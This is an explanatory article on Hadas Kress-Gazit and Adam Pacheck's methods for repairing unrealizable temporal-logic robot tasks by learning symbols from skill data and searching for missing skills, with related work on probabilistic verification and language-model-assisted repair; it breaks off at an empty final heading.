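# Hadas Kress-Gazit's work on repairing robot tasks with learned skill abstractions

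## Robot tasks written in logic, and why some cannot be guaranteed

Hadas Kress-Gazit is a roboticist at Cornell University who works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for describing a system, stating what it must do and proving whether it will. Her main subject is synthesis. A user writes a task for a robot in a precise logical language, and an algorithm either computes a controller that carries out the task or proves that no controller can. Between 2019 and 2023 she published four papers with Adam Pacheck, also at Cornell, about what to do when no controller can carry out the task.

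The series began with *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit, 2019), a robotics symposium paper that turned sensor data from a robot's skills into logical symbols and searched for one extra skill that would make an impossible task possible. *Finding Missing Skills for High-Level Behaviors* (Pacheck, Moarref and Kress-Gazit, 2020) added algorithms that can also suggest changes to skills the robot already has. A longer paper under the 2019 title (Pacheck, James and colleagues, 2021; published in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2023) compared the two kinds of search and extended them to more tasks and sensors. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, 2022; published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2023)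 took account of what happens while a skill is running and automatically tried to build suggested skills as real motions.

### Skills and symbols

A skill is a controller that the robot runs from start to finish, such as one that moves a block from one place to another. Its precondition is the set of states from which it can start, and its postcondition is the set of states in which it can end. A postcondition may contain quite different outcomes. In an example from the 2019 paper by Pacheck and colleagues, a robotic waiter tries to set a fork down beside a plate, but the fork may slip from the gripper and land on the plate or on the floor.

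The physical state of a robot and its surroundings is a list of real numbers, such as positions and angles. The logic uses symbols, which are true-or-false statements about the world. The grounding of a symbol is the set of physical states in which it is true. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit illustrate this with a point that moves over a grid of nine unit squares. The symbol x₀ is true when 0 ≤ x < 1, and y₀ is true when 0 ≤ y < 1, so if these two are the only true symbols, the point is in the lower left square. The symbols do not distinguish between positions within that square. The logic works the same way whether a person defined the symbols or an algorithm learned them from data.

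### Saying what should happen over time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, and each step records which symbols are true at that moment. The sequence is infinite because many robot tasks, such as keeping the water glasses at a table full, have no natural end.

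| Formula | Reading | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| ○p | next p | p is true one step later |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| ◇p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| □p | always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| □◇p | always eventually p | p is true again and again, without end |

The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until" (U). "Eventually p" (◇p) abbreviates True U p, and "always p" abbreviates ¬◇¬p. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) uses these operators to express tasks such as visiting four rooms in any order, keeping out of a corridor, or going to a certain room if the robot sees a certain person. Classical planning languages usually describe only a state that the robot should reach.

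Synthesis for arbitrary LTL formulas is very expensive: in the worst case, the time it takes grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit's work therefore uses a fragment called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity(1), for which efficient algorithms exist. A GR(1) specification has the form

φₑ → φₛ

and means "if the environment keeps the assumptions φₑ, the robot meets the requirements φₛ". Each side has three parts:

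- an initial part, which describes the first step and contains no temporal operators;
- a safety part, made of formulas □(…) that constrain each step and the one after it;
- a liveness part, made of formulas □◇(…) about what must happen again and again. On the environment's side, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit call these fairness assumptions.

"Environment" here means everything the robot does not directly choose, including the outcomes of its own skills. The robot chooses which skill to run, so a skill's precondition becomes a safety requirement that the robot must not run the skill unless one of the precondition's states holds. A postcondition becomes a safety assumption about the environment that one of the postcondition's states will follow after the skill runs.

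The fragment cannot directly express ◇□p, which requires p to become true at some unknown point and stay true forever, though Kress-Gazit and colleagues reported in 2009 that most specifications they had met in practice fitted the format. The arrow is more troublesome, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Once the environment breaks an assumption, the specification holds whatever the robot does, so the user has no guarantee.

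### Synthesis as a game

The synthesis algorithm treats a specification as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment first chooses the next truth values of the world's symbols, within its safety assumptions. The robot then responds with a skill that its safety requirements permit. The robot wins if it satisfies every liveness requirement again and again, or if the environment breaks an assumption. The algorithm plans for the environment's worst possible choices, so a winning strategy works for any choices the assumptions allow, and it needs no estimate of how likely each outcome is.

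The algorithm computes the winning states, from which the robot can guarantee success whatever the environment does. It starts with every state as a candidate. For each liveness requirement, it keeps the states from which the robot can force a visit to a state that satisfies the requirement and then move to another candidate. It also keeps states from which the robot can prevent the environment from satisfying the assumptions made about it. Removing one state can disqualify others, so the algorithm repeats the test until it removes no more states.

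If the robot can win from the initial states, the specification is realizable, and the computation yields a strategy. Otherwise, the specification is unrealizable, and the algorithm can produce a counter-strategy, which describes how the environment can make the robot fail. The environment may force the robot into a dead end where every move would violate a safety requirement, or keep it in a loop that never reaches one of its goals.

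Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) caution in their review *Synthesis for Robots* that a synthesized controller is correct only at the level of the abstraction. It is correct in every environment the model allows, but a robot running it can still fail if the model is wrong about the physical world.

### Two rooms

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, A and B. The symbol a is true when the robot is in A and b when it is in B, and exactly one of them is true at any time. The skill toB starts in A and ends in B, except that the robot sometimes fails to get through the doorway and ends up back in A. The skill toA starts in B and always ends in A. When no skill is running, the robot stays where it is. It starts in A, and its task is to visit both rooms again and again:

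□◇a ∧ □◇b

The postcondition of toB goes into the assumptions as

□((a ∧ toB) → ○(a ∨ b))

This permits both outcomes, which is enough to make the task unrealizable. Each time the robot runs toB, the environment can choose outcome a. It can do so forever without breaking any assumption, so the robot never reaches B. The counter-strategy is a loop that keeps the robot in A whenever it tries to leave.

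Computing the winning states gives the same result in two rounds (in the papers a state also records the active skill, but the rooms are enough here). The first round removes A, because the robot cannot force a visit to B from there. It keeps B, because the robot is already in B and can get to A with toA. The second round removes B too, because the task requires a visit to A, which is no longer a candidate. No winning state is left, so even a robot that starts in B cannot guarantee the task.

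One remedy is a fairness assumption:

□◇(b ∨ ¬toB)

In words, again and again the robot is either in B or not running toB, so the environment can no longer hold it in A forever while it keeps trying to reach B. The specification becomes realizable because the robot can run toB until it works, then run toA, and start over. The assumption doesn't limit the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.8 and n = 5, this is about 3 in 10,000, so a user could reasonably accept the assumption. But if somebody has locked the door, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

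The simpler assumption □◇b would also make the specification realizable, but the robot could then satisfy the specification by sitting in A with no skill running, which would make the assumption false and the whole implication true.

The other remedy is a better skill. If toB always ends in B, its postcondition shrinks from ○(a ∨ b) to ○b, and the robot can alternate between the rooms without any fairness assumption. Both remedies strengthen the left side of the arrow, but the fairness assumption is only a belief about the doorway, whereas an engineer can build a controller to meet the smaller postcondition and test whether it does.

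### What to do with an unrealizable task

Before Pacheck's papers, much of the research on unrealizable robot tasks aimed to explain the failure. In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (2013), Vasumathi Raman and Kress-Gazit gave users feedback on why a specification had no controller. Later tools let a user step through a counter-strategy. In the two-room case, the explanation would point to the second outcome of toB. Such explanations don't change what the user asked for, but they leave the user to find a fix. Pacheck and colleagues note in the journal paper that even experts find it difficult to work out the cause of a failure, let alone a solution.

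A second line of work restricts what the environment is assumed to do. In 2013, Rajeev Alur, Salar Moarref (later a co-author of the 2020 paper) and Ufuk Topcu used counter-strategies to derive new assumptions that rule out the behaviour defeating the robot. The user keeps the task and the skills, but the guarantee covers fewer situations. The environment may still break an assumption while the robot is working. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) present a system that detects when a safety assumption has been broken, relaxes it to admit what the robot has just observed, and then looks for new skills that make the task achievable again. They demonstrated it with a Hello Robot Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, in a factory-like setting.

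The user can also accept a weaker task. Georgios Fainekos studied in 2011 how to revise a temporal logic specification that a robot cannot satisfy, and the 2018 review lists several methods that look for the revision closest to the original. The planner in *LTL-D* (Ren, Miller and colleagues, 2024) looks for a way to satisfy a relaxed form of the task if a change in the surroundings makes the original infeasible during execution. For the two-room robot, relaxing the task might mean dropping the demand to visit B, so the guarantee would not cover the user's original task.

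Pacheck and Kress-Gazit chose to change the robot's skills because the user wanted this task in this environment, and earlier repairs had either narrowed the environment or removed goals. In the journal paper, Pacheck and colleagues say that they give the robot additional capabilities "instead of changing what we would like the robot to do". Holding the task and environment fixed is a preference that will not suit every case. If a door is locked, for example, no controller can get the robot through it, and the user would do better to revise the task.

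Changing skills also shifts work to engineering. In the first three papers, the algorithms describe suggested skills only in symbols, and the user picks one and works out how to make the robot do it. Some suggestions are physically impossible. In an example from Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, a robot setting a table cannot reach past the plates and cups in front of it without knocking over a cup. Their last paper therefore tests each suggestion against the robot's actual motions.

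### Kress-Gazit on formal methods and robot learning

While this series was appearing, much of robotics turned to policies trained on large collections of demonstrations. Kress-Gazit addresses how the two approaches relate in a talk called "Formal Methods for Robotics in the Age of Big Data". She gave it in the University of Toronto's *Robotics Institute Seminar Series* in October 2024, at Princeton University in March 2025, and at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute on 20 March 2026. In the abstract she asks "what role can, and should, formal methods play in advancing robotics?" She lists their promise, their challenges and their synergies with data-driven methods as topics, but does not answer the question there.

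In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit and researchers at the Toyota Research Institute (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) object to the habit of judging a learned policy by its success rate alone. One of their pancake-making policies completed the task in only 4 of 23 runs, yet it flipped the pancake in all 23. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements, but failed in all 8 runs from the same arrangements after someone reorganized the lab.

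Among their proposals is signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous measurements. For a robot arm that pushes a bowl across a table without touching the table, they write

□((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25))

which means that whenever the sensor registers contact, the height z of the arm's tip must exceed 0.25. Software can then compute from the recorded data whether a run satisfied the formula and by what margin. Runs in which the arm never touched the bowl scored far above the rest, through the same property of implications that lets the two-room robot win by sitting still. The formula therefore needs a companion that checks whether the bowl moved.

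In this proposal, the logic measures what a learned policy did but does not guarantee what it will do on its next run. Kress-Gazit and colleagues see supplying the state information as the main difficulty. A simulator provides the location of everything, but on a physical robot the values in the formula have to come from joint readings, sensors and trained classifiers.

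## Turning recorded skill executions into symbols and formulas

A person defined the symbols a and b for the two-room robot. For their physical robots, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit instead compute symbols from recordings of the robots' skills, using a method that Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) developed in *From Skills to Symbols*.

### Which symbols a robot needs

Konidaris and colleagues begin with what the symbols are for, which is checking whether a sequence of skills will work. Suppose the robot is somewhere in a set of states Z and plans to run skill o₁ and then skill o₂. It can be sure of starting o₁ only if all of Z lies inside that skill's precondition. If Z₁ is the set of states in which o₁ could end, the whole plan works exactly when

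Z ⊆ Pre(o₁) and Z₁ ⊆ Pre(o₂)

A longer plan adds more tests of the same kind. The robot therefore needs symbols for the sets of states in which its skills can start or end, and it can ignore distinctions that don't affect its skills.

Z₁ depends on Z, and there may be infinitely many sets Z to consider. Konidaris and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a skill sets the variables it changes to much the same values wherever it starts, so a single postcondition can describe the result. The skill "walk through the door you are facing" breaks this assumption because each door leads to a different room, so they split it into one skill per door.

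Under a strict form of the assumption, they prove that the symbolic model predicts exactly the set of states the robot could reach. Under a looser form, where a skill starts may affect where it ends but never which skills can follow. They prove that the model then still correctly predicts whether a plan can be carried out, though the predicted set of states may be wrong. Both proofs take the preconditions and postconditions as known, but on a physical robot an algorithm has to estimate them.

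### From recordings to symbols

Each recording contains the state before a skill, the state after it, and a list of the skills that could have started from the first state. Pacheck and colleagues turn these into symbols as follows:

1. Split any skill that has different outcomes from different starting states.
2. Find the masks. A skill's precondition mask marks the variables that affect whether it can start. An effect mask marks the variables that change, and each possible outcome has its own.
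3. Group the variables into factors, which are sets of variables that always change together.
4. For each outcome and each factor it changes, fit a distribution to the recorded end values. This is either a Gaussian or a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump on every recorded value and adds the bumps up. The grounding of the new symbol is everything within five standard deviations of the mean.
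5. Merge symbols whose data look the same. For single variables, a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of values. For larger factors, the algorithm compares means and variances.
6. Train a classifier to recognize the states from which each skill can start, and list the combinations of symbols whose groundings lie inside that region.

Five standard deviations is a generous margin. If the end positions follow the fitted Gaussian, a new one falls outside the grounding about once in 1.7 million runs. If they follow some other distribution with the same mean and variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that no more than 4% fall outside. The margin also admits positions that no recording came near.

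The algorithm creates symbols only from the outcomes of skills, so a place where no recorded execution ended has no symbol. In one test, Pacheck and colleagues deleted all the data on a skill that moves a green block from location C to location B. The algorithm then produced no symbol for the block being in B, so a user could not have mentioned that place in a task.

### The block that sometimes lands in G

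The green block belongs to a set-up with Baxter, a two-armed research robot. One skill moves the block from F to C, but C is raised above the table and the block sometimes ends up in G instead. Seven symbols describe the block's position, and they are easier to follow with readable names:

| Block in | x symbol | y symbol | z symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | xF | yF | low |
| G | xC | yF | low |
| C | xC | yC | high |

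The seventh symbol, yB, belongs to location B. G has no symbols of its own because it shares its x position with C and everything else with F. Landing in G therefore changes only x, while landing in C changes all three coordinates. In the GR(1) specification, the skill's postcondition reads:

□(FtoC → [○(xC ∧ ¬xF) ∧ rest unchanged] ∨ [○(xC ∧ yC ∧ high ∧ ¬xF ∧ ¬yF ∧ ¬yB ∧ ¬low) ∧ rest unchanged])

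The first bracket describes the block in G and the second describes it in C. The environment determines which outcome occurs each time the robot runs the skill.

"Rest unchanged" abbreviates a clause s ↔ ○s for every remaining symbol s. Without these clauses, the environment could set the other symbols to any value, so a red block across the table could change position while the robot moved the green one. Other formulas keep every learned symbol fixed when no skill is running and make the symbols of one factor mutually exclusive.

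Preconditions restrict the robot. For the skill that moves the block from C to B, the learned rule is

□(¬○yC → ¬○CtoB)

which means that the robot may run the skill at the next step only if yC is true then. The algorithm found that the y coordinate alone was enough to decide, because C was the only recorded place with that value (about −0.3 metres). A block hovering anywhere along the same line would also pass the test.

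To write a task, the user adds symbols for outside events, which the environment may change freely. In the Baxter task, a symbol called Switch determines whether the red or blue block should be on top of the other and whether the green block should be in F or C. Another skill retries the move from G to C and can also fail, so Pacheck and colleagues add a fairness assumption that it will eventually succeed. The skill that starts from F doesn't need this assumption, because even its bad outcome leaves the block where the robot can try again.

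### Three set-ups

Pacheck and colleagues tested the method on three sets of objects, two with Baxter and one with a Kinova arm.

| | Baxter Blocks | Baxter Plates | Kinova Vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills given | 9 | 6 | 48 |
| Skills after splitting | 20 | 7 | 48 |
| Recorded executions | 1,052 | 100 | 860 |
| Symbols | 19 | 9 | 18 |
| Formulas describing the skills | 83 | 35 | 195 |
| Synthesis time for the original task | 1 second | 1 second | 22 seconds |
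| States in the strategy | 256 | 124 | 232 |

In Baxter Blocks, the state is the x, y and z positions of three blocks, which the robot's wrist cameras read from printed tags. Most of the splitting came from skills that move whichever block, red or blue, is at a given location, because these skills change different variables depending on which block is there.

The Kinova arm moves three vials among six places, two in a central rack and four in outer racks. It can move a vial between the central rack and an outer one in either direction, which gives 16 skills per vial. A motion capture system measures the x and y positions. Both coordinates change in every move, so the algorithm puts them in one factor and produces one symbol for each vial in each place.

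Baxter Plates is the hardest case for symbol generation. The robot replays demonstrated movements to carry two plates between areas for clean, set and dirty plates, and the state is an image from a fixed camera. The software shrinks the image to 120 × 72 grey pixels, then uses independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to reduce the 8,640 values to five. The nine resulting symbols mix information about the two plates, so a user has to look at combinations of symbols to locate a plate, and the task has to specify both plates even when only one matters.

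In all three set-ups, an oracle determined which skills the robot could run, and the robot ran one of them at random. The oracle used the objects' measured locations, even for the plates, where the symbols came only from images. The preconditions were therefore learned from labels that required someone to know beforehand when each skill could start.

### What the guarantee covers

The synthesized strategy is guaranteed to succeed whichever learned outcome occurs, but the guarantee does not cover outcomes missing from the data. If the green block rolls off the table and no recording contains such a fall, the fall violates an assumption about the environment, so the guarantee no longer holds.

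Such a gap is more likely when there is less data. The Kinova recordings average about 18 runs per skill. An outcome that occurs in 10% of runs has a 15% chance of never appearing in 18 independent runs (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15), so if each of the 48 skills had one such outcome, about seven would go unrecorded. Baxter Blocks has about 117 runs per original skill, which lowers the chance of missing such an outcome to a few in a million. Synthesis does not use these probabilities and treats any outcome missing from the data as impossible. Meng and Kress-Gazit's recovery system can detect when an assumption of this kind is violated, but only after the violation has happened.

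Data can also yield outcomes that never happen. In Baxter Plates, the compressed images lost so much detail that the algorithm learned a false outcome for two skills: the robot tries to set a plate and no plate moves. An adversarial environment could choose this outcome forever, so Pacheck and colleagues added a fairness assumption to the specification that each skill eventually moves its plate. An extra outcome is less dangerous than a missing one because it makes the strategy more cautious. However, the added assumption could itself be broken, and one of their repair algorithms later exploited it.

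The preconditions contain errors too. One Kinova skill moves the green vial from an outer rack to the left side of the central rack. That leaves four places for the red and yellow vials, and 12 ways to arrange them without putting both in the same place. The algorithm also learned 12 combinations, but two of them put both vials in the same place, so it omitted two arrangements that are physically possible. Pacheck and colleagues point out one of the impossible combinations, and the other appears in their printed formula.

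The impossible combinations do no harm while the robot is working, because two vials never share a place. The omissions rule out moves the arm could make, so a feasible task might look unrealizable. Accepting an arrangement from which the arm cannot start would be a worse error, because the strategy might then depend on a skill that fails.

### Estimating failure when sensors are noisy

Even with a perfect model, the robot has to know which symbols are true. Pacheck's system marks a symbol as true if the state it reads falls inside the symbol's grounding, and it makes no allowance for a wrong reading. Kress-Gazit addressed sensor error in separate work. The abstract of her talk *When and why will my robot fail?* starts from the premise that "perception is never perfect".

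*Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2022) estimates the probability that a given controller will violate a signal temporal logic formula within a fixed time. Simulating the robot many times with random noise would also work, but it is slow. If the robot fails once in 1,000 runs, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes some 100,000 runs. The paper's method instead uses a score that measures how far each run is from violating the formula. It first relaxes the definition of failure until about half of all runs count as failures, then tighten it in stages that each keep about half of the remaining runs, so ten halvings reach a probability of about one in 1,000.

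Within each stage, the method needs new examples of noise that causes failure. It takes a known example w₀, draws fresh random noise w₁, and chooses a point on the ellipse

w₀ cos θ + w₁ sin θ

that still counts as a failure at that stage. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, a formula gives the parts of the ellipse that qualify. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, extended the method to systems they can only simulate, where the algorithm estimates those parts from runs at different values of θ.

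They tested it on a simulated car that a neural network steers through merging traffic using 240 laser range readings. With noise on every reading, the method estimated a 0.5% chance of failure, compared with 0.4 ± 0.05% from the same number of ordinary simulations. The noise that caused failures fell into three clusters. In one, the car missed its driving goal, mainly by colliding; in another, it slowed down too much; and in the third, it did both. Engineers can use such examples to see what needs fixing.

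The method did worse on a simulated plane that has one noisy actuator and lands on a wire. It estimated a 0.026% chance of failure, about a fifth of the 0.13 ± 0.02% found in 50,000 ordinary simulations. Scher and colleagues have no error bound for nonlinear systems like this one. Their bound for linear systems limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, but the plane's estimate was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake when certifying a robot as safe.

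The results also assume that the noise distribution is known and does not depend on the robot's state. A camera that misreads the plates more often in some arrangements than in others would violate that assumption, and Scher and colleagues leave camera errors to future work. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address part of this gap in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They build models of a perception component from data and prove that the models are conservative, which earlier methods had assumed. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), an overview, describes another approach, in which the robot plans over a probability distribution of possible states so that it can account for its uncertainty when choosing actions.

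## Searching for the missing skill

Pacheck, Kress-Gazit and their co-authors developed two ways to search for changes to the robot's skills that would make an unrealizable task realizable. Enumeration lists possible new skills and tries them one at a time. Synthesis-based repair changes the rules of the game between the robot and its environment until the robot can win, then translates those changes into skills.

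### Trying candidates one by one

In principle, a new skill could start from any set of symbolic states and end in any other, which leaves far too many possibilities to test. For the 2019 version of enumeration, Pacheck and colleagues assumed that the new skill has the precondition of some existing skill and changes the same variables as some existing skill. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each effect mask, list every combination of learned symbols for the variables it marks. These combinations are the candidate postconditions.
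2. Look for dead ends in the counter-strategy and find the skills that lead to them.
3. Pair the precondition of each of those skills with each candidate postcondition, leaving out skills the robot already has.
4. Add one candidate to the specification, run synthesis again, and keep the candidate if the specification is now realizable. Repeat this for every candidate.

The user then receives all the candidates that worked. If the counter-strategy has no dead ends, the algorithm has to try the preconditions of every skill. The journal version can also test combinations of several new skills.

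Suppose an obstacle occupies location B on Baxter's table, so the user adds a rule that the green block must never be there:

□¬(xC ∧ yB)

B and C have the same x position. The task requires the green block to be in F when Switch is on and in C when Switch is off. Baxter can move the block from F or G to C, from C to B, and from B to F, so the only way back from C to F is through B. The environment can leave Switch off until the block reaches C, then turn it on permanently. The robot must then either leave the block in C and miss its goal, or run CtoB and break the rule.

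The dead ends in this counter-strategy lead back to CtoB, whose learned precondition is yC. The algorithm paired that precondition with different postconditions to make 62 candidates and tested them in 163 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds each. Six of them made the task realizable. One of the six has the postcondition xF ∧ yF ∧ low, so it moves the block straight from C to F.

Another of the six takes the block to the x position of F but the y and z positions of C, where it would float in the air, because no formula requires anything to be underneath a block. Under the learned formulas, CtoB can start wherever yC is true and leaves x unchanged, so it would carry the floating block to the x position of F and the y position of B. The rule allows this because that position is not location B, and the skill from B to F could probably then move the block to F.

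### Changing the game until the robot can win

Synthesis-based repair, which Pacheck and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from the set of winning states that synthesis has computed and tries to enlarge it. Call the current set Z. Let v be a state, and let e′ be a possible set of values for the world's symbols at the next step. The algorithm computes two sets:

- R₁ contains the pair (v, e′) if the robot has a permitted response to e′ that takes it into Z.
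- R₂ contains v if v is not yet in Z and the environment could choose at least one e′ for which (v, e′) is in R₁.

From a state in R₂, the robot can reach Z if the environment chooses a good outcome. The algorithm deletes the outcomes that don't lead to Z. In the two-room example, only B is in Z after the first round of synthesis, so the algorithm deletes the outcome A from toB. This gives the improved skill, which always takes the robot through the doorway.

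The algorithm can also relax preconditions. It looks for states from which the robot could reach Z if a skill were allowed to start there, and adds those states to the skill's precondition. It must not change the user's safety rules or the rule that the robot runs one skill at a time.

To invent new skills, the algorithm adds blank skills that can start in any state and end in any other, as long as the symbols do not contradict each other. It then makes these skills specific by deleting the unhelpful outcomes. The earlier algorithm tried to give all the blank skills the same postconditions, which could make the repair fail, so in the journal version Pacheck and colleagues change only one blank skill at a time.

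The algorithm runs synthesis again after each round of changes. Once the specification is realizable, the algorithm extracts a strategy and compares the skills in it with the robot's original skills. The differences are the suggestion. To find another suggestion, the algorithm forbids this one and repeats the search.

For the green block, this produced 50 suggestions in 70 seconds. One suggestion has three new skills, all for situations with the red block in D and the blue block in A. The first skill moves the green block from G to any of four places, including F and a point in mid-air. It has four possible outcomes because the algorithm deletes only those that would make the robot fail. An engineer doesn't have to reproduce all four, because a strategy that can handle any of them also works if the skill always ends in F.

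### Results on six unrealizable specifications

Pacheck and colleagues tested both methods on six specifications, which they made unrealizable by adding a rule or taking something away from the robot. The first four are about Baxter's blocks, the fifth is about its plates, and the sixth is about the Kinova arm's vials.

| | What makes the task unrealizable | Enumeration: suggestions | Enumeration: seconds | Synthesis-based: suggestions | Synthesis-based: seconds |
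|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green block must never be in B | 6 | 163.2 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | Robot must never run CtoB | 3 | 171.6 | 36 | 47 |
| 3 | Robot does not have CtoB | 68 | 6,420 | 32 | 49 |
| 4 | No data on CtoB, so no symbol for B | 17 | 2,868 | 35 | 32 |
| 5 | Robot must not remove a plate somebody still wants | 9 | 1,214 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | Red and green vials must never both be in the central rack | 22 (stopped early) | 25,167 | 25 | 381 |

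Specifications 2 and 3 describe almost the same physical situation, since the robot cannot use CtoB in either. Specification 2 forbids the skill, which creates dead ends that point to location C, while specification 3 removes the skill and creates no such dead ends. Enumeration therefore tested 62 candidates in three minutes for specification 2 and 1,172 candidates in 107 minutes for specification 3. A user whose robot has lost a skill may do better to keep it in the model and forbid its use.

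The vial task needs at least two new skills, so enumeration has to test pairs. Pacheck and colleagues stopped it after seven hours. Synthesis-based repair finished in just over six minutes. One of its suggestions is a set of three skills that move a vial from one outer rack to another without using the central rack.

Enumeration's suggestions are nevertheless easier to read, because they resemble skills the robot already has and the algorithm tries one new skill before two. Synthesis-based repair doesn't try to keep its suggestions small. One of its suggestions for the vials relaxes the preconditions of four skills, two of which move the yellow vial and aren't needed for the repair. Those two appear only because of choices the algorithm made while extracting a strategy, and a different order would probably have produced a different suggestion.

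Its suggestions also specify where every object is. Many of the 50 suggestions for the first specification differ only in where the red and blue blocks are, so the user has fewer than 50 distinct choices. By contrast, the C-to-F skill from enumeration inherits the precondition yC and applies wherever the other blocks are.

Either method can miss a repair that exists. Enumeration misses any skill that needs a new precondition or changes a new set of variables, though it found suggestions for all six specifications. Synthesis-based repair failed to find a useful suggestion for the plates.

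### Suggestions that satisfy only the formula

Many suggestions from both methods are physically impossible. For the first three specifications, every suggestion that relaxed a precondition involved blocks floating in the air or sharing the same space. The user can rule these out by adding formulas, which was essential for the vials. Until Pacheck and colleagues required that only one vial move at a time and that no two share a place, the suggestions involved a single arm moving several vials at once. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit later automated the rejection of impossible suggestions.

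The plates caused a different problem. Two people can each ask for a plate, and specification 5 forbids the robot from taking a plate away while its owner still wants it. The robot cannot set the green plate when the blue one is already in place, so it gets stuck if the person with the blue plate asks first. Enumeration tested 3,840 candidates and found nine repairs. One repair adds two skills that allow moves the original skills exclude, setting the green plate while the blue one is there and clearing the blue plate while the green one is there.

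The only suggestion from synthesis-based repair was to change the skill that sets the green plate so that it does nothing. This repair exploits the false outcome in which no plate moves, together with the fairness assumption that Pacheck and colleagues had added to counter it:

□◇(setGreen → σ₈)

where σ₈ is a learned symbol that becomes true when the plate moves. The repair algorithm deleted the real outcome and kept the false one. The robot can then run the skill forever without σ₈ ever becoming true, which breaks the assumption and so satisfies the specification. The green plate never reaches its place.

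Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) check for this kind of loophole in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. They remove the robot's initial and safety requirements and replace its goals with the impossible □◇False, so the robot can win only by making the environment break an assumption. If the robot can still win from a state that the environment can reach, the original specification has the loophole. Running this check on every suggestion would have flagged the repaired plates specification, because the robot can win by running the do-nothing skill forever.

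A strategy can be formally correct and still make no progress. In tests on four kinds of task, including flying a quadcopter, Conner and colleagues found that some assumptions about retried actions produced strategies that led the robot into loops from which it could never reach its goal. They therefore check each strategy before turning it into a controller.

The 2020 version of synthesis-based repair had another flaw: it treated people's requests like the outcomes of skills. Both are environment symbols, so the algorithm could delete a request as well as a bad outcome. When Pacheck and colleagues ran it on the plates, all its suggestions restricted what people could ask for. In one, if both plates were set and only the person with the green plate still wanted it, that person had to withdraw the request so that the robot could move the plate.

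The journal version prevents this. Whenever the algorithm restricts a skill's outcomes, it adds back every combination of values for the user's symbols. A repair can then limit where a plate ends up but not what a person requests. The change also lets the algorithm repair tasks in which the robot must react to outside events.

The revised algorithm also misses some repairs. Pacheck and colleagues removed the false outcomes from the plates model by hand, so that the do-nothing suggestion no longer worked, and the algorithm found no repair. The task needs two new skills that end in particular states, but synthesis removes those states from Z before the repair begins, and the algorithm can only suggest new skills that end in states in Z. Enumeration can find the repair because it doesn't depend on Z.

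### Asking a language model for candidates

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which Kress-Gazit coauthored, keeps the basic cycle of proposing skills and checking them with synthesis, but uses a large language model to make the proposals. Pacheck's tasks are unrealizable before the robot starts, whereas in *INPROVF* the robot already has a working strategy when an event violates an assumption about the environment. Meng and Kress-Gazit's earlier recovery system also addresses such violations.

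In one example, a robot is carrying a full cup from one area of a factory to another when the cup unexpectedly becomes empty. A safety rule forbids empty cups in the area ahead, and the robot has no skill for turning back halfway. INPROVF proceeds in four steps:

1. The language model describes the symbols and the robot's current strategy in plain English.
2. It receives these descriptions along with the task and the violated assumption, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.
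3. A parser checks the format, and a synthesis tool checks whether the new skills make the specification realizable.
4. If they don't, software analyses the counter-strategy and tells the model which safety rule a skill breaks or which goal the robot cannot reach. The model then tries again, up to a limit of five rounds.

In the cup example, one rejected proposal would have driven the robot into a space occupied by a cone. A successful proposal returns the robot to where it came from, so it can put the cup down and wait for someone to refill it.

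Meng and colleagues tested the system on 12 violations in four simulated workspaces, with three runs for each, using OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024. The system found a repair in 35 of the 36 runs (97%). The success rate fell to 56% without the English descriptions and to 72% without feedback from the counter-strategy.

On the small factory example, INPROVF took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for the earlier synthesis-based repair method. The 92 seconds exclude about 84 seconds of preparation, done once before the robot starts work, so INPROVF takes longer in total for a single violation. Its advantage is clearer in the larger workspaces, where the earlier method never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When Meng and colleagues let it run longer on one violation, it ran out of memory after more than five hours. They caution that the comparison may be unfair,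 because the language model runs on highly optimized graphics hardware and their repair code is not optimized.

The language model's mistakes do not weaken the guarantee, because the system accepts only skills that pass the formal check. But that check tests realizability, so it would also accept a skill that works by making an assumption false. It also does not establish that the robot can physically carry out the new skill. If the model fails five times, a repair may still exist.

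### Learning the missing skill from failures

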